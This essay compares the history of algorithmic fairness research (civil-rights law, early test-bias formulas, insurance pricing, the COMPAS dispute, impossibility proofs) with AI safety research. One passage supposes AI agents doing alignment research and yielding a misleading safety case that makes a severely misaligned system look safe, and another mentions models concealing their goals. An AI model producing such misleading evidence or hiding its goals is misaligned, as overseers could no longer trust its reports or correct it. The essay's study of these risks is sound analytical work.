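# Algorithmic Fairness Research as a Precedent for AI Safety

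## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

Algorithmic fairness is research on whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and on how to make them do so. Typical cases are a court using a computer-generated score to decide whom to detain before trial, or an employer using one to decide whom to interview. AI safety is research that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems; most people in the field mean catastrophic harm, up to and including human extinction. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend. Fairness entered mainstream machine learning some years before safety did, and people on several sides now use its history to predict how safety research will develop, though their predictions differ.

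The two fields began with different groups of people. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) says that the fairness movement is a little over a decade old and that a coalition of civil rights groups, academics and journalists led it. He is a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and then moved on to other topics, so he writes as a disillusioned insider. Alignment research began with a smaller group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose writings on existential risk drew in many of today's prominent researchers. A handful of established academics, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, then introduced the subject to machine learning researchers more widely.

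Mainstream uptake means that a research topic enters the main machine learning conferences, university groups and company teams. It brings money, students and respectability. It also brings in people who usually decide which method is better by comparing one number.

### Error rates, proxies and validity

A fairness metric is a formula that scores a model's decisions for fairness, usually by comparing groups. The most disputed ones come out of a table like this, for an imaginary tool that sorts 200 defendants:

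| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged (40 of 120, or 33%). The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed (20 of 80, or 25%). The predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend (60 of 100, or 60%). A defendant who would not reoffend wants a low false positive rate, while a judge looking at a "high risk" label wants to know how often such labels are correct. Because these two measures have different denominators, the same table can look good by one and bad by the other.

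Error-rate parity requires the false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups. Predictive parity requires a "high risk" label to be right equally often in each group. Much of the argument over such criteria goes back to COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for White ones. As Narayanan points out, COMPAS nonetheless satisfied other statistical criteria of fairness, which may be incompatible with equal error rates. Choosing a criterion therefore means taking a position on what fairness is.

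Anyone who fills in the "Reoffended" column has to use arrests or convictions, because courts do not observe crimes themselves. Those records are a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, is usually a proxy too. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept its users say it measures.

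A hiring product gives a plain example of its absence. Narayanan cites a test of Retorio, which rates job applicants from video. The same recording earned a much higher score after the testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face, so the score was hardly a measure of aptitude for the job. The product could still have passed a bias audit, which checks a decision tool for differences in outcome between groups, if the bookshelf raised everyone's score equally.

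### Fairness as a model to copy

To some people in the safety community, fairness seemed to have won the acceptance their own field lacked. In 2022, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* recalled working at a large technology company's AI lab, where it was a faux pas to bring up the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), even over lunch. Colleagues saw doing so as distracting, rude and a sign of low status. By contrast, the commenter said, the profession had come to regard fairness as its own responsibility. The commenter explained that engineers take their moral duties mostly from social feedback and seldom from argument, and that the society around them already cared about discrimination. As evidence, the commenter cited an open letter in which Percy Liang and other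 well-known researchers condemned Yannic Kilcher for training a language model on a hateful message board and letting it post there.

The hope was to give alignment the same standing. The commenter expected this to make the field more political and bring in newcomers who would not feel at home on LessWrong, and thought it might not be good on net. They asked whether a good outcome would become more likely if the share of capable machine learning researchers who saw alignment as their job tripled, but every newcomer was on the other side of the community's cultural divide. Another commenter thought such an alliance would be bad for safety. They complained that developers were already listing bias under "risks", and that the risks section for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 dwelt on stereotyped pictures of flight attendants and builders, which made larger dangers look smaller. These are impressions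 on a forum, and the theory of why fairness spread rests on one person's recollections and an anecdote, but the comments show that the hope and the worry were present in the same conversation.

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, made a more careful case. It relies on the idea of a governance demand, which he defines as social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society at large. Examples are "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". Lawmakers and professional bodies rarely impose a standard that looks impossible to meet. A company can call a demand unreasonable when the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but this is much harder once the technique has been published. Researchers can therefore legitimise a demand in advance by showing that it can be met.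 Critch thought fairness research was doing this for an existing demand, and was thereby legitimising AI governance in general.

He also gave scores, which he called entirely subjective. Fairness research got 6 out of 10 for its helpfulness to existential safety, meaning the prevention of risks on the scale of human extinction, and 5 for its educational value. For helpfulness, interpretability, which tries to make a model's reasoning understandable to people, got 8, and preference learning, which teaches systems what people want and which Critch counts as part of alignment, got 1. This ranking conflicts with the view that fairness is a distraction from safety. His neglect scores for fairness fell from 7 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, with a forecast of 2 for 2030, so he did not think the field was short of attention. He added that most fairness researchers did not have existential safety in mind.

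Critch attached the condition that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even to make a demand look more legitimate, because then nobody could trust the next claim that a demand was feasible. Critics of fairness research say in effect that the field broke this condition. Critch also hoped the work would get researchers to notice the society around their inventions, but Narayanan, one of these critics, thinks statisticians and engineers liked the fairness framing because it let them set the social setting aside and work on a clean technical problem.

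*What the AI safety debate can learn from the techlash*, published by Tech Policy Press, is more mildly optimistic. It lists algorithmic fairness, product safety and data privacy among the fields that struggled for a while before arriving at shared frameworks and methods, and it advises simply that AI safety should not start from scratch.

### The warning, in four claims

Narayanan judges that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He thinks fairness is a property of a whole decision system, including the officials and procedures around the algorithm. An essay in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter he writes with Sayash Kapoor, similarly criticizes the widespread assumption in AI that safety is a property of models. As a prediction about safety research, the warning contains four separate claims.

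1. The question narrows to what fits a formula.
2. Scores improve while outcomes in the world do not.
3. Companies and regulators accept the score as proof of compliance.
4. Growth comes from researchers who do not share the founders' aim.

Narayanan illustrates the narrowing in claim 1 with a thought experiment. If ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime not yet committed, or to a score that a defendant can neither understand nor challenge. Comparing error rates between groups would not address either objection. Andrew Selbst and co-authors use the term "formalism trap" for the underlying mistake of treating a mathematical definition as if it captured the whole of a social concept. Evidence that researchers, funders and auditors stopped asking certain questions once a metric existed would support claim 1 better than a large number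 of formal papers. The papers alone would not be enough, since a field can add formulas without dropping anything. Evidence against the claim would be work outside the metrics that kept pace with the formal work and changed decisions. Narayanan grants that there is plenty of such work, and that experts in the field recognise the need for appeals and human oversight. But he complains that they have found it much harder to get institutions to adopt those protections than to get them to fix a statistical disparity.

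Testing Claim 2 requires measuring both the score and how people fared, and researchers often have only the first. *AI Mismatches* (2025) notes that techniques for removing bias typically rely on existing data sets both to make the correction and to judge whether it worked. A better score under those conditions is little evidence that anyone is better off. The claim would gain support from deployed systems that met their metric while the people subject to them did no better, and it would lose support wherever a measured disparity led to a fix that made a noticeable difference to people. Narayanan lists some partial successes of that kind, which he thinks are few: Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, and British police altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He credits these changes to public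 scrutiny and legal pressure.

For catastrophic risk, the second measurement is mostly unavailable because the outcome that matters most has not happened. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a possible consequence. Alignment research has to aim at proxies for alignment. If AI agents come to do that research, they may make mistakes unlike human ones, across more evidence than people can check well. The result could be a badly misleading safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). Researchers would then believe that a severely misaligned system was safe, even though no agent had set out to deceive them. This argument is about a plan for the future and has no observed case behind it, but it describes claim 2 in its most dangerous form.

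The evidence on compliance is easier to find, since laws, contracts and marketing are public. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits. As far as Narayanan knows, none of them has let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance at all. Claim 3 holds where a passing score ends the inquiry, but not where a regulator keeps investigating after a good score or where a bad score has consequences for the company, such as a cancelled launch. If a metric had high construct validity, accepting a passing score as proof would be sensible regulation and exactly what Critch hoped for. So claim 3 describes a harm only to the extent that claim 2 is true.

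The fairness case is less clear on claim 4 than the warning suggests. *AI Mismatches* attributes the early focus on mathematical definitions to the machine learning researchers and legal scholars who initially dominated the field. If that is right, the formalisers were there from the start and did not arrive later to dilute someone else's project. Much depends on whether the founders are taken to be civil rights organisations or the researchers who wrote early technical papers. Safety has a more clearly defined founding group. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA told a Stanford workshop of safety and fairness researchers that the safety community had close ties to effective altruism (a movement for doing the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the rationalist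 movement around forums such as LessWrong. She argued that this shared outlook had made the community enviably good at building its field.

A change of aim should therefore be easier to detect in safety than it was in fairness. Surveys and first-hand accounts might show one, if newcomers report reasons for joining that differ from the founders' and choose different problems as a result. Growth in the number of safety papers will not, because it doesn't measure motive. The claim would be weakened if newcomers took up the founders' aim. It would also be weakened if they never took up that aim but did equally useful work on the founders' problems, though it would then be true as worded and wrong only as a warning.

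Even if all four claims hold for fairness, a single case can show that research can go this way and suggest how, but not how often it happens. A single case also cannot separate the causes. Narayanan thinks the fairness framing also appealed because companies feared liability under anti-discrimination law and because unequal treatment provokes immediate moral reactions. Neither reason has an obvious counterpart in research on, say, whether a model is concealing its goals. The choice of precedent matters too, since someone who began with product safety from the Tech Policy Press list might reach an optimistic forecast by the same method. We also cannot compare this history with one in which nobody invented fairness metrics. Many scholars believe that small technical fixes held off deeper reform, but Narayanan, who is sympathetic to them, concedes that this is hard to test. The fairness case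 can therefore supply at most a list of failures to check for, and checking for them requires evidence from AI safety itself.

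## The historical record of fairness, from civil-rights law to formulas

Psychologists began writing formulas for fair tests because of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, more than forty years before computer scientists took up the subject. The Act forbade racial discrimination, among other kinds, by bodies that received federal money, including universities (Title VI), and by employers (Title VII). Universities and employers commonly used tests, and it was unclear how the law applied to a test that everyone took on the same terms but one group mostly failed.

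### Griggs and the three-step test

The Supreme Court answered that question for employers in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a plant in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Before Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the departments where White people worked. On the day the law took effect, Duke began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two general aptitude tests in addition to having a high school diploma. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

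The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against it. The Court held that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices and not only at motives, so an employer had to show that a requirement had a manifest relationship to the job. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Duke had adopted its requirements without meaningful study of whether they predicted good work. White employees hired without diplomas under the older rules had continued to perform well and earn promotions.

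Duke also relied on a clause in Title VII that permits professionally developed ability tests. The Court used the 1964 Senate debate to interpret the clause. Opponents of its first draft thought it would protect even a bad test if a professional had designed it, and Senator Case of New Jersey warned that employers could then discriminate while appearing to comply. The Senate rejected that draft and accepted a narrower one. Case's worry resembles the modern complaint that companies offer a passing score as proof of compliance, and he raised it two years before anyone published a quantitative measure of test bias.

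The opinion's figures on the racial gap come from outside Duke's plant. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of White candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke used. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, writes that White employees were almost ten times as likely to meet Duke's requirements, but that ratio appears to come from the EEOC case, which involved a different employer.

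Griggs established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group without justification. Congress wrote the full three-step doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Suppose a company rejects anyone with a criminal record. A rejected applicant must first show, usually with statistics, that this particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The company can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the example of an employer that won't hire school bus drivers with recent convictions for driving under the influence. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well and that the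 employer refused to adopt.

In August 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued common guidance on hiring tests, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). It included the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) reproduces. Under this rule, the agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group was less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. For example, if an employer hires 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, which is below 0.8 and gives the agencies reason to look further.

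The ratio measures only disparity. Assessing business necessity and alternatives requires evidence about the job, which other parts of the guidelines told employers how to gather. The ratio is also a rough measure of disparity. A company that promotes 98% of one group and 90% of another passes comfortably with a ratio of 0.92, although it denies promotion to members of the second group at five times the rate. Federal agencies have since moved away from disparate impact enforcement and begun withdrawing the guidelines, though the statute still allows such claims, as the National Law Review reported in *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

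### Formulas for fair tests, 1966 to 1976

Researchers were already defining bias in tests before the Court ruled. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces a decade of this work, starting in 1966 with T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service. Cleary's definition uses a regression line, the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another. For the SAT, an admissions test, the line predicts college grades from scores for all students together. The test is biased against Black students if those with a given score consistently earn better grades than the line predicts.

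She checked this at three state-supported colleges, identifying Black students from admissions records, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias, and later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn. The definition preserves one part of fairness, that a prediction shouldn't underestimate anyone. But it doesn't question the grades themselves or address how many students from each group a college should admit.

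The Association of Black Psychologists, founded in 1969, immediately called for a moratorium on standardized tests, which it thought schools and employers were using to deny people economic opportunities. In 1974 the NAACP demanded an end to the use of tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Supporters of testing worried that interviews would be even more subjective. Cleary's regression line could not settle whether colleges should rank applicants by test at all, because it only measures how well a test predicts.

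In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's approach assumed a perfectly relevant and unbiased measure of success. He also wanted people to judge how a test is used, not just the test itself, since the same scores can lead to different results depending on where an institution sets its cutoff. His own criterion requires the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same for every group. Two years later Nancy Cole proposed that people capable of succeeding should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, the criterion known as predictive parity, under which the people selected succeed equally often in each group.

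An imaginary employer shows how far apart these are. It receives 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would do the job well. The employer hires 50 people from this group, and 40 of them succeed. In group B only 30 applicants would do the job well, perhaps because they went to worse schools. If the employer hires from group B in order of test score, each criterion tells it to stop at a different point:

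| Hired from group B | Of whom succeed | What now matches group A | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% of those hired succeed | Linn |
| 30 | 21 | One hire for each applicant who would succeed | Thorndike |
| 36 | 24 | 80% of capable applicants get the job | Cole |
| 40 | 25 | Hiring rate is four-fifths of group A's | Four-fifths rule |

The number of people hired from group B doubles from the top row to the bottom row. The hiring rates in the second row, 50% and 30%, fail the four-fifths rule but are exactly fair by Thorndike's criterion.

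Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that this kind of conflict was built into the definitions. He restated them as correlations between three things: a person's group (A), test score (R) and later performance (Y). Writing r for correlation, the amount by which a fair test may correlate with group is:

- r(A,R) = r(A,Y) / r(R,Y) under Cleary's definition;
- r(A,R) = r(A,Y) under Thorndike's;
- r(A,R) = r(A,Y) × r(R,Y) if group must make no difference to the score among people who perform equally well;
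- r(A,R) = 0 if scores must not vary with group at all.

If group correlates with performance at 0.2 and a test correlates with performance at 0.5, the test may correlate with group at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0 and count as fair, depending on the definition. Oddly, Cleary's definition allows a fair test to correlate more strongly with race the worse it predicts performance. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are unrelated. Computer scientists reached similar results during the COMPAS dispute of 2016.

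Darlington concluded that people should stop looking for a neutral definition of fairness. He proposed a "culturally optimum" test, which requires someone to state, as a number, how much predictive accuracy they would give up to select more people from a disadvantaged group. This made explicit a value judgment that was hidden in the other formulas.

### Why the first wave faded

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness in 1976. Its lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, considered what is now called error-rate parity. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions then seems to have stopped almost immediately. Several of the people involved had already described its problems. Linn complained that the models contained unstated values. Novick and Petersen thought that the criteria obscured the underlying problem of how to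 justify compensating people for disadvantage, and that some could even legitimize the discrimination they were supposed to correct. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results disappointing. No statistic had proved able to identify a fair test unambiguously, and the public's view of fairness often conflicted with the profession's.

Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that interest in the work died as it lost touch with the needs of society, politics and the law. They were machine learning researchers at Google writing to warn their own field, and the statements they quote also fit a simpler explanation, that the theorists had run into a question statistics could not answer. Either way, the mathematics was correct, but it produced too many defensible answers and no reason to prefer one.

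One technique that survived was differential item functioning, which Janice Scheuneman introduced in 1979 to check individual test questions for bias. A question counts as unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to get it right, whatever their group. In practice, the best available measure of ability is often the person's score on the whole test. The check became routine because test producers could easily run it with their own data, and test designers still use it to find questions to review. But if every question disadvantages a group to the same extent, the group's total scores fall too, and the check can't detect the problem.

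In 1981 the United States Employment Service began using a formula to remove disparities between ethnic groups, ranking candidates against others of their own group instead of against everyone. There was no public debate beforehand. The practice, which critics called race-norming, became bitterly controversial. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, the same law that wrote the three-step procedure for arguing disparate impact cases into Title VII.

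### The parallel dispute over insurance

Insurers sort people by expected cost rather than ability, but they met the same objections. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) begins the American story in 1881, when life insurance companies started to charge different rates by race. Prudential and Metropolitan penalised Black policyholders and justified this with average death rates. In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a bill to ban the practice. His opponents cited mortality statistics, while Chappelle and his allies argued from what Black Americans could achieve in future, and they won. Five other states passed similar laws.

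In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists argued that pricing insurance by risk class was discriminatory. The industry replied with "actuarial fairness", under which each person should pay for their own risk. Suppose two equally large groups have members who cost an insurer an average of $500 and $800 a year. Actuarial fairness requires premiums of $500 and $800, and a shared premium of $650 would be unfair to the cheaper group. This definition protects people from paying for someone else's claims, but it excludes the questions of why the second group costs more and whether insurers should be allowed to divide people that way. Insurers promoted the idea in advertisements and presented the subject as too technical for activists. By the early 1980s, they had defeated proposals for a federal law against pricing insurance by sex.

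Credit scoring is an even closer precedent for treating a score as proof of compliance. Ochigame cites Martha Poon's research on Fair, Isaac & Company, which sold statistical scorecards to lenders. In the 1970s the company used the language of statistical objectivity to prevent an extension of anti-discrimination law that would have banned its scorecards. It also worked to make statistical scoring the accepted way for lenders to show they were obeying the law.

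Ochigame's essay is openly hostile to corporate definitions of fairness, and its account of the 1970s insurance campaign relies on a then-unpublished book by the historian Caley Horan. The industry's motives were probably more mixed than the essay suggests. The MIT Media Lab's *Supposedly Fair Algorithms Can Perpetuate Discrimination* explains that individual risk pricing had been spreading since the Second World War, partly because it let companies attract customers who were cheap to insure and leave expensive ones to competitors. Insurers therefore had a commercial reason for the practice well before they needed to defend it morally. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) also finds that algorithms do not simply repeat old biases, since some algorithmic biases renew them while others reverse the earlier order.

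Unlike the metrics that came later, the insurers' actuarial fairness equated fairness with accurate prediction, so an accurate price could not be unfair. Modern researchers usually treat fairness as a separate requirement that may reduce accuracy. Ochigame, despite his criticism, acknowledges that this reflects a wide recognition that optimising for profit or low risk can itself discriminate.

### Computer science takes up the problem

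*Discrimination-aware Data Mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) brought the subject into computer science by looking for discrimination in records of past decisions. Suppose a bank refused 20% of loan applicants from one neighbourhood, but 60% of the minority applicants from the same neighbourhood. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 3. A high enough ratio marks a pattern as potentially discriminatory, though it doesn't show whether the bank had a good reason for the difference. The method preserves the legal idea of comparing people in similar circumstances, and the paper also uses it to look for indirect discrimination, where something like a postcode stands in for race.

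*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) defines fairness in terms of individuals, requiring that similar people receive similar treatment. Let d(x,y) measure, from 0 to 1, how different persons x and y are for the purpose at hand, and let M(x) be the system's probabilities of assigning each outcome to x. The distance between M(x) and M(y) must never exceed d(x,y). For example, if two loan applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points.

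The outcome then depends on who decides how different two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues took the measure of difference as given and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose it. In 1966 the industrial psychologist Robert Guion wrote that people with equal probabilities of success on the job should have equal probabilities of being hired, which Hutchinson and Mitchell classify as a special case of the same idea. Guion also saw that this rule is hard to apply, because an employer can observe success only after hiring someone and can never observe a probability.

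Feldman, Friedler and colleagues translated the law into a formula most directly, in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). They used the four-fifths rule to define disparate impact, which occurs when one group's selection rate is no more than 0.8 of the other's. They then asked whether a program could predict a person's protected group from the remaining data. If it could, a model trained on that data might reproduce the disparity, and they proposed altering the data until such predictions failed.

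This let programmers test for disparate impact and act on it, but it left out the rest of the legal argument. The agencies took a ratio of 0.6 as a reason to ask whether the test measured ability to do the job, and whether a better test existed. Under the formula, a ratio of 0.6 is already disparate impact, even if the employer has an excellent reason for its test. An employer with a useless test could still pass. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes how 0.8 became a common threshold in later work. It also points out another weakness in any requirement of equal selection rates. An organisation can satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and picking at random from the other.

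In 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, giving researchers in the new field a place to meet. The workshop ran for several years, and a separate conference called FAT* began in 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, took on the conference in 2019, and it was renamed FAccT in 2021.

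The conference's name had always covered more than metrics, and so did its programme. Hutchinson and Mitchell presented their history of failed test-fairness formulas at the 2019 meeting in Atlanta. Weinberg's *Rethinking Fairness* (2022) assembles 58 critiques of computational fairness from 2015 to 2021, and this conference was her main source among conference proceedings. Because she was looking for criticism, the count doesn't measure how common such work was, but her search does show that the formulas did not displace wider questions at the field's own conference.

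The law was already an incomplete statement of justice before computer scientists simplified it. Weinberg summarises Anna Lauren Hoffmann's argument that fairness research inherited its limits from American anti-discrimination discourse, which concentrated on individual wrongdoers and on one kind of disadvantage at a time. On this view, lawyers and judges had done part of the narrowing. A civil rights movement that wanted better schools, jobs and incomes could bring a claim about a hiring test, and a computer scientist could then turn one step of that claim into a ratio.

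### What the order of events can prove

Cleary's definition appeared in 1966 and the actuarial campaign ran in the 1970s, so the habit of reducing fairness to a formula began before the subject entered machine learning conferences. This rules out the simplest version of the warning for AI safety, which is that entering those conferences started the habit. The documents are good evidence of what was dropped at each stage, because anyone can compare the three legal steps with the 2015 definition, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Published papers rarely record whether managers or officials stopped asking about business necessity once a ratio was available.

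A better explanation may be that the two waves arose under similar conditions. In both, the law made statistical evidence valuable, and institutions that wanted to keep their tests or models needed a defensible way to show that these were fair. There are also only so many ratios to equalise when a decision involves two groups, a yes-or-no selection and a later success or failure. That would explain why Hardt and colleagues arrived in 2016 at the criterion Cole had published in 1973.

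Mainstream uptake may have changed how long the formulas last. The definitions of the 1970s faded within about a decade, except for the check on single questions, which test producers could run themselves. Large companies built the later metrics into software, and Weinberg names IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Google's ML-fairness-gym. A criterion included in a toolkit can stay in use even if researchers never agree that it is the right one.

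## Proofs about fairness metrics and the case against relying on them

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the COMPAS risk score, which judges used in decisions such as whom to release before trial, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the score, answered that it was unbiased. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones measure bias. Before the end of the year, researchers had proved that no realistic score could be unbiased by both measures.

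ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They kept only defendants scored before trial, and had at least two years of records for 7,214 of them. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as "higher risk". It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

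| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value of "higher risk" | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two error rates, and Northpointe relied on the bottom row. Northpointe said its label was about equally reliable for both races, and that the difference in errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica replied that things look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica's reporters that the same score could be unbiased from the sentencer's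 perspective and biased from the defendant's.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data set had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, gender, criminal record and later reoffending, and reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Different reoffending rates can't easily explain that result, but the regression left out other things the COMPAS questionnaire asked about, such as drug use.

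### Why the error rates had to differ

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that the two measures of bias are mathematically related. Within any group, its result connects the base rate (p), the share who reoffend, with the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the predictive value of a flag (PPV).

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags p(1−FNR)N of them. Since a share PPV of all flags is correct, every correct flag comes with (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

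FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

A group's false positive rate is the product of p/(1 − p), (1 − PPV)/PPV and 1 − FNR, where p is the group's base rate, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose a tool sorts two groups of 1,000 people, and in both groups 60% of its flags are correct and it misses 40% of reoffenders. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the tool must wrongly flag a different share of the non-reoffenders in each.

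| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17.1% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although the tool's flags are correct equally often in both groups and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. To flag only 17.1% of group A's innocent members, the tool can make only 86 wrong flags there. If 60% of flags must still be correct, it can make only 129 correct ones, and would catch 25.7% of group A's reoffenders instead of 60%. A more accurate tool could still catch 300 reoffenders with only 86 wrong flags, but its flags would then be correct 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, which breaks predictive parity.

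Another way to reach parity is to flag 160 more people in group B who would not reoffend. The false positive rate is then 40% in both groups, but nobody in group A is better off.

In Broward County 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again, so a score with roughly equal predictive value for both groups had to have somewhat unequal error rates. The identity doesn't show that the gap had to be as large as it was. It also takes the base rates of arrest as given. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both races while overstating how much crime Black defendants commit.

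*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) describes the same problem in lending. American lenders refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model trained on such records learns the error, and a fairness check that treats the same records as correct will not detect it.

Chouldechova also worked out what unequal errors cost people. Suppose a court gives a penalty t_H to everyone labelled high risk and a smaller penalty t_L to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average extra penalty for Black defendants is

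(t_H − t_L) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for White defendants)

If people rated high-risk received a twelve-month penalty and everyone else received none, the COMPAS false positive rates would give Black non-reoffenders about two and a half months more on average than white non-reoffenders. Chouldechova found that the gap in these rates persisted even among people charged with misdemeanours who had few earlier offences. Equalising the overall rates might therefore leave gaps within such subgroups, and someone would have to decide how finely to divide people.

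Chouldechova thought balancing error rates could be right in some uses, even though the score would then usually mean different things for different groups. She did not want courts to give up on statistical tools, which tend to predict more accurately than professionals do. But she described fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so the idea that metrics are incomplete appeared in one of the papers that made the mathematics famous.

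### The general theorem and its exceptions

A tool that uses probabilities instead of a yes-or-no label meets the same obstacle. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions on such a tool:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group.
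- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

COMPAS roughly satisfied calibration, but ProPublica in effect complained that it violated the two balance conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The three tests conflict when base rates differ because calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate p. If y is the average score of the group's reoffenders and x is the average score of everyone else in it, then py + (1−p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1−p) × (1−y). With base rates of 50% and 30%, x must equal 1 × (1−y) for one group and about 0.43 × (1−y) for the other. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. When base rates are equal,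 the conflict disappears, and even a useless score that assigns everyone the base rate passes all three tests.

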